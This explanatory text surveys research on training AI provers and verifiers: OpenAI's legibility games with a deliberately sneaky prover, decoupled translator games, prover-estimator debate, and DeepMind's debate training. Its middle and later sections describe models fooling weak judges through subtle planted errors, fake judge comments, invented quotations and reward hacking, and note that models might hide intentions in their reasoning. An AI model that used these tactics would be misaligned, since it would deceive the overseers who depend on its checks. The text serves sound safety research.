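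Suppose a prover earns 1 point for each accepted answer. It can be careful, which deducts 0.1 points per answer and makes it always right, or careless, which deducts nothing and makes it wrong 30% of the time. The verifier loses 1 point when it accepts a wrong answer and 0.05 points when it asks a question. The question exposes every wrong answer and never makes the verifier reject a right one.

| | Verifier asks | Verifier doesn't ask |
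|---|---|---|
| Careful prover | prover earns 0.9, verifier loses 0.05 | prover earns 0.9, verifier loses 0 |
| Careless prover | prover earns 0.7, verifier loses 0.05 | prover earns 1, verifier loses 0.3 |

If the prover is careful, a verifier that can choose whether to ask scores 0.05 points more by not asking. The prover then earns more by being careless, which gives the verifier a reason to ask again. In the only Nash equilibrium, the prover is careless a sixth of the time and the verifier questions a third of the answers. About 3.3% of all answers are then wrong but accepted, and the verifier loses 0.05 points on average.

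A verifier that commits to questioning every answer also loses 0.05 points, but it never accepts a wrong answer, because the prover's best reply is to be careful. It could do better by committing to question a random 40% of the answers. A careless prover would then earn 0.88, still less than a careful one, and the verifier would lose only 0.02 points. The verifier therefore doesn't need to question every answer, as long as the prover can't predict which ones it will question.

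The commitment helps only if the question exposes enough wrong answers. If it exposed just one in five, a careless prover would earn 0.94 even if the verifier always asked. The prover would stay careless, and 24% of all answers would be wrong and accepted. The prover must also be able to avoid its mistakes by taking more care, which it can't do if it believes something false.

The verifier also has to commit to a standard for accepting the reply. If it must ask a question but may then accept any reply, the prover has no more reason to be careful than before. The evidence threshold in Zhang and colleagues' protocol is such a standard. The challenge-first prompt that Sedoc and colleagues gave Haiku is a weaker commitment, because Haiku decides in each dialogue when it is "highly confident" enough to accept. A verifier that learned from experience could become confident more easily as the prover's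 record improved, and the prover could be less careful and still be accepted.

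## Training provers and verifiers against each other

Developers can also make answers easier to verify without any dialogue. They train the prover to write solutions that a weak verifier can judge correctly, and retrain the verifier when the prover finds ways to fool it. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI applied this idea to two models from the GPT-4 family, the larger with about a thousand times the pretraining compute of the smaller. The larger model, as prover, wrote solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and the smaller model, as verifier, scored them.

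OpenAI researchers trained provers and verifiers against each other to fix a side effect of ordinary training. When they rewarded the prover only for correct final answers, its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer, solved each problem in several ways and ended up largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimized ones, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). A later paper, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), makes the same point in its title. It tests whether a verifier can work out the answer from the question and the reasoning.

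### Helpful and sneaky provers

One model plays both provers, and the prompt tells it which one to play. Both should write solutions that the verifier scores highly, but the helpful prover's should be correct and the sneaky prover's should be wrong, with a subtle flaw in an otherwise coherent explanation. Sonnet had only instructions when it defended wrong answers against Haiku, whereas the sneaky prover also learns from its successes.

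Each round of training has three steps:

1. The verifier trains on right and wrong solutions in equal numbers, and learns to score right ones higher. In the first round the solutions come from the original prover. Later rounds add solutions from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains on a separate set of problems, half the time in each role, while the verifier stays fixed.
3. The prover's new solutions go into the verifier's training data for the next round. Both models then start again from their original state, so only the data changes.

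The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for the same problem and role. Here is what the prover earns for a solution 0.6 points above the average, and for one below it:

| Solution | Helpful prover | Sneaky prover |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 0.6 above average | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Wrong, 0.6 above average | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Right or wrong, below average | −1 | −1 |

The last row puts being convincing ahead of playing the assigned role, so a sneaky prover loses less with a convincing right answer than with an unconvincing wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put the role first, but it worked worse. Under that reward, the two provers developed different styles, which even a very small model could tell apart throughout training. The researchers suspect that the verifier then learned to recognize the style instead of checking the mathematics.

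Both rewards depend on whether a solution is correct, so computing them requires an answer key. Training the verifier requires the same correctness labels.

### What changed over the rounds

To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues froze them and trained new sneaky provers to attack them. The attackers needed more training steps to find an exploit in later rounds. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute, but verifiers with a thousandth remained exploitable for several more rounds.

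These results measure how difficult an attack is, not soundness. The researchers say there is no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover of the same kind.

The size of the verifier mattered during training too:

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak provers, poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Sneaky prover needed more steps to succeed in later rounds |
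| Equal | Accurate provers, poor legibility, no gain in the verifier's robustness |

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. Another possible reason is that a verifier able to solve the problem has little need for a readable solution. They also say that the settings for the smallest and largest verifiers may have been poor.

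The sneaky prover's errors became subtler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly found that Shawna is 9 but then claimed that 5 × 9 is 36. In the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, making Shawna 15 and her father 75. Checking the arithmetic exposes the first error but not the second, which a verifier can find only by comparing the solution with the question.

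### What the human raters could judge

The main human study had 75 raters, who made 15,983 judgments with a limit of 45 seconds each. The analysis left out four raters who did no better than chance. The remaining raters became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions from round to round. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as those of the original model, which got far fewer problems right. The training therefore raised accuracy and left the solutions about as readable as they were at the start.

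The raters saw balanced numbers of right and wrong solutions, so their average accuracy doesn't show how strongly their acceptance of a solution suggests that it is right. A rater who accepts 95% of right solutions and 45% of wrong ones is 75% accurate, as is one who accepts 55% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. By the odds rule, acceptance by the first rater multiplies the odds that a solution is right by 2.1, and acceptance by the second multiplies them by 11.

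The wrong solutions in this study were also mistakes by the helpful prover or the comparison models. Only an earlier pilot tested deliberate deception, and its ten raters became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions as the rounds went on. They had a minute for each solution and saw the rounds in order over a month, so Kirchner and colleagues warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the results. Fatigue could explain the decline, but learning can't, since it should have made the raters more accurate.

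If the decline is real, the same training made one prover's solutions easier for people to judge and the other's harder. A user would need to know which prover wrote a solution before taking its apparent clarity as a reason to trust it.

People also disagree about what "legible" means. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) contrasts this approach, in which legibility depends on how well a weak verifier can reject bad answers, with one in which it depends on whether a person can follow the reasoning. It points out that a solution can be coherent from line to line and still skip a step that only a strong model could fill in.

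### The accuracy cost

The helpful prover was less accurate than the prover trained only for correct answers. OpenAI says its method achieved half the improvement of correctness-only training. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, by Yegon Kim and Juho Lee, puts accuracy at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only prover. Together, these figures imply that the original model was right about 40% of the time.

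This loss is called the "legibility tax". The experiment may overstate it, because the prover had to solve the problem and explain it in the same text. The comparison with the final correctness-only model may also be unfair, since an earlier version of that model was less accurate but easier to read. But without human raters, developers have no principled way to tell when to stop training.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model find the answer in whatever way works and another write it up. They suggested this partly for safety, because pressure on the reasoning that a model uses to solve a problem might teach it to hide its intentions in that reasoning.

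Kim and Lee built such a system in February 2026. They train a solver only for correct answers and then freeze it. A faithful translator must rewrite the solver's solution without changing its answer. A sneaky translator sees the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier learns to tell right answers from wrong ones in both translators' output.

The faithful translator has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong. In the theoretical game, its reward is still higher if the verifier accepts its proof, so on those problems it is rewarded for the same thing as the sneaky translator. The actual training uses a different reward, under which the faithful translator loses points for a wrong answer even when its proof is convincing.

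The paper proves that the game with a leading verifier is at equilibrium exactly when three conditions hold:

- The faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer.
- The verifier accepts every translation whose answer is right.
- The verifier rejects every solution whose answer is wrong, whoever wrote it.

The conditions refer only to final answers, and the proof allows the verifier to be a perfect classifier. A verifier that could solve every problem would satisfy the last two conditions even if the solutions were unreadable. (The corresponding theorem in the OpenAI paper has the same gap.) Any pressure towards readable solutions must therefore come from using a verifier too weak to solve the problems, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

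For the experiment, Kim and Lee used Llama 2 7B as solver and translator, and Qwen2-1.5B as verifier. These are the accuracies on 1,024 test problems:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. This is a fairly modest achievement, because a translator that copied the solution word for word would also reach 57.0% accuracy. It is harder to tell whether the translations are easier to check. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and the faithful translator's solutions became shorter and more structured. The paper does not measure whether people could judge the translations better.

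The first gap Kim and Lee list is the lack of human tests. They also want to try other rewards and training settings, and to let the prover in the ordinary game reason before it writes its proof. That prover's lack of separate reasoning may explain part of the 22.3% in the table, since the decoupled system had a solver to do the reasoning.

### A training test of prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate is a theoretical method for dealing with a prover that hides its error in a step nobody can check. The prover splits its claim into smaller claims, and a second model, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks the claim whose estimate it thinks is most wrong and splits it further. This continues until a claim is simple enough for a trusted judge to check.

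Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play this game, which they describe as the first full test of its kind. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading comprehension test with passages of up to several thousand words. The prover and estimator both started as Llama 3.2 1B, and GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash served as the trusted judge. The estimator was trained to give accurate probabilities, and the prover was rewarded for exposing the estimator's errors and reaching correct answers.

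Neither model clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate it gave probabilities near 50% even though it had access to the passage. The prover's average reward stayed negative or close to zero, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Its smaller claims were often barely related to the claim they were supposed to support. Larger models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better.

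Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between incentives and optimization. The theory assumes that each side finds a near-optimal strategy, but the small adjustments of reinforcement learning didn't lead the models there. Irrelevant smaller claims made the judge's verdicts noisy, so the estimator had little to learn from, and its poor estimates gave the prover no clear errors to exploit.

This account of what went wrong is plausible, but the paper goes too far in calling the failure structural and ruling out scale as an explanation. Its own list of limitations includes small models, little computing power and shallow debates. The prover was updated only once every five iterations, so it had at most 20 updates in a run of 100 iterations. A prover that has barely changed is weak evidence of where longer training would lead, and it doesn't fit the abstract's claim that the models learned to exploit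 the estimator's weaknesses.

The experiment shows that a correct reward is not enough to get such a game started. The paper's proposed next steps seem sensible: making the judge's verdicts reliable, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and only then letting the prover adapt to it. The last step would be to test for hidden errors, which this experiment did not measure.

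### A critic and a fixed judge

It isn't clear whether any laboratory has used OpenAI's method to train a released model. The closest later work from a large laboratory is by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style mathematics problems, rewarding it by the share of eight votes it won from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The judge was not trained, unlike the verifier in the OpenAI experiment, and training used no answer key.

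With no opponent, the model soon learned to win votes with wrong answers. It began to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also found that untrained model judges are easy to exploit in mathematics, where ordinary wrong solutions fooled them.

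Kenton and colleagues then added a critic whose reward was the share of votes the solver lost. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training with the answer key. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling with further training, which is more useful because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks and stop there.

Adding a round in which the solver replied to the critic made no difference with the normal judge, but it helped when the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from such replies when the models were not being trained, so rebuttals may help more during training, at least with a weak judge.

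The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early runs it won almost every debate with long critiques, so it needed a word limit. It also invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question when it faced the weakened judge. Wells and co-authors (2026) also trained with a critic, and accuracy rose while the critic's exploitation of the judge got worse. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic helped only when the judge checked its claims.

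### What training adds to a challenge

In all these experiments, either the judge stays fixed or the verifier learns only to give better verdicts. The same is true of other recent work on training verifiers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) rewards a model for correctly labelling a solution as right or wrong, and *Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies how to learn a reliable verifier for a fixed model. No paper from 2026 seems to train a verifier to ask better questions. The main example of such training is still *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), which rewarded the verifier's questions only if the dialogue ended with the right verdict.

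When an answer key exists, a developer could reward the verifier more directly for posing informative challenges. The developer could put the same challenge to a prover defending a right answer and to one defending a wrong answer, and reward the verifier only if the reply defending the wrong answer is less likely to pass.

Training can also improve how the prover responds to challenges. *ReCrit* (2026) rewards a model for correcting a wrong answer after criticism and penalizes it for giving up a right one. This training made models with 4 and 9 billion parameters more accurate after criticism on scientific questions. In a challenge protocol, a prover that gave up fewer right answers would raise both coverage and *a*, the chance that an honest prover gives an adequate reply.

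Clearer solutions could raise c, the chance that the verifier carries out a check correctly, but the guarantee must also cover sneaky provers, which don't have to write clearly. Training doesn't bound the false-pass rate either, because the prover a user meets may have learned tricks missing from the verifier's training data.

A fixed verifier that only scores written solutions can also be exploited, because anyone with a copy can test solutions in private and submit the one that scores highest. Even if the verifier rarely accepts wrong solutions, the chance that it accepts at least one grows with the number of attempts, as it does with retries in a dialogue.

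Practice helps a prover much less when the verifier draws its question at random after the prover has committed to an answer. In the Freivalds check, a wrong matrix passes at most half the time however much the prover practices, because the verifier draws the random list later. A language model that asks about whichever step looks weakest is easier to prepare for, because a prover with a copy of that model can learn what it tends to ask and which replies it accepts.
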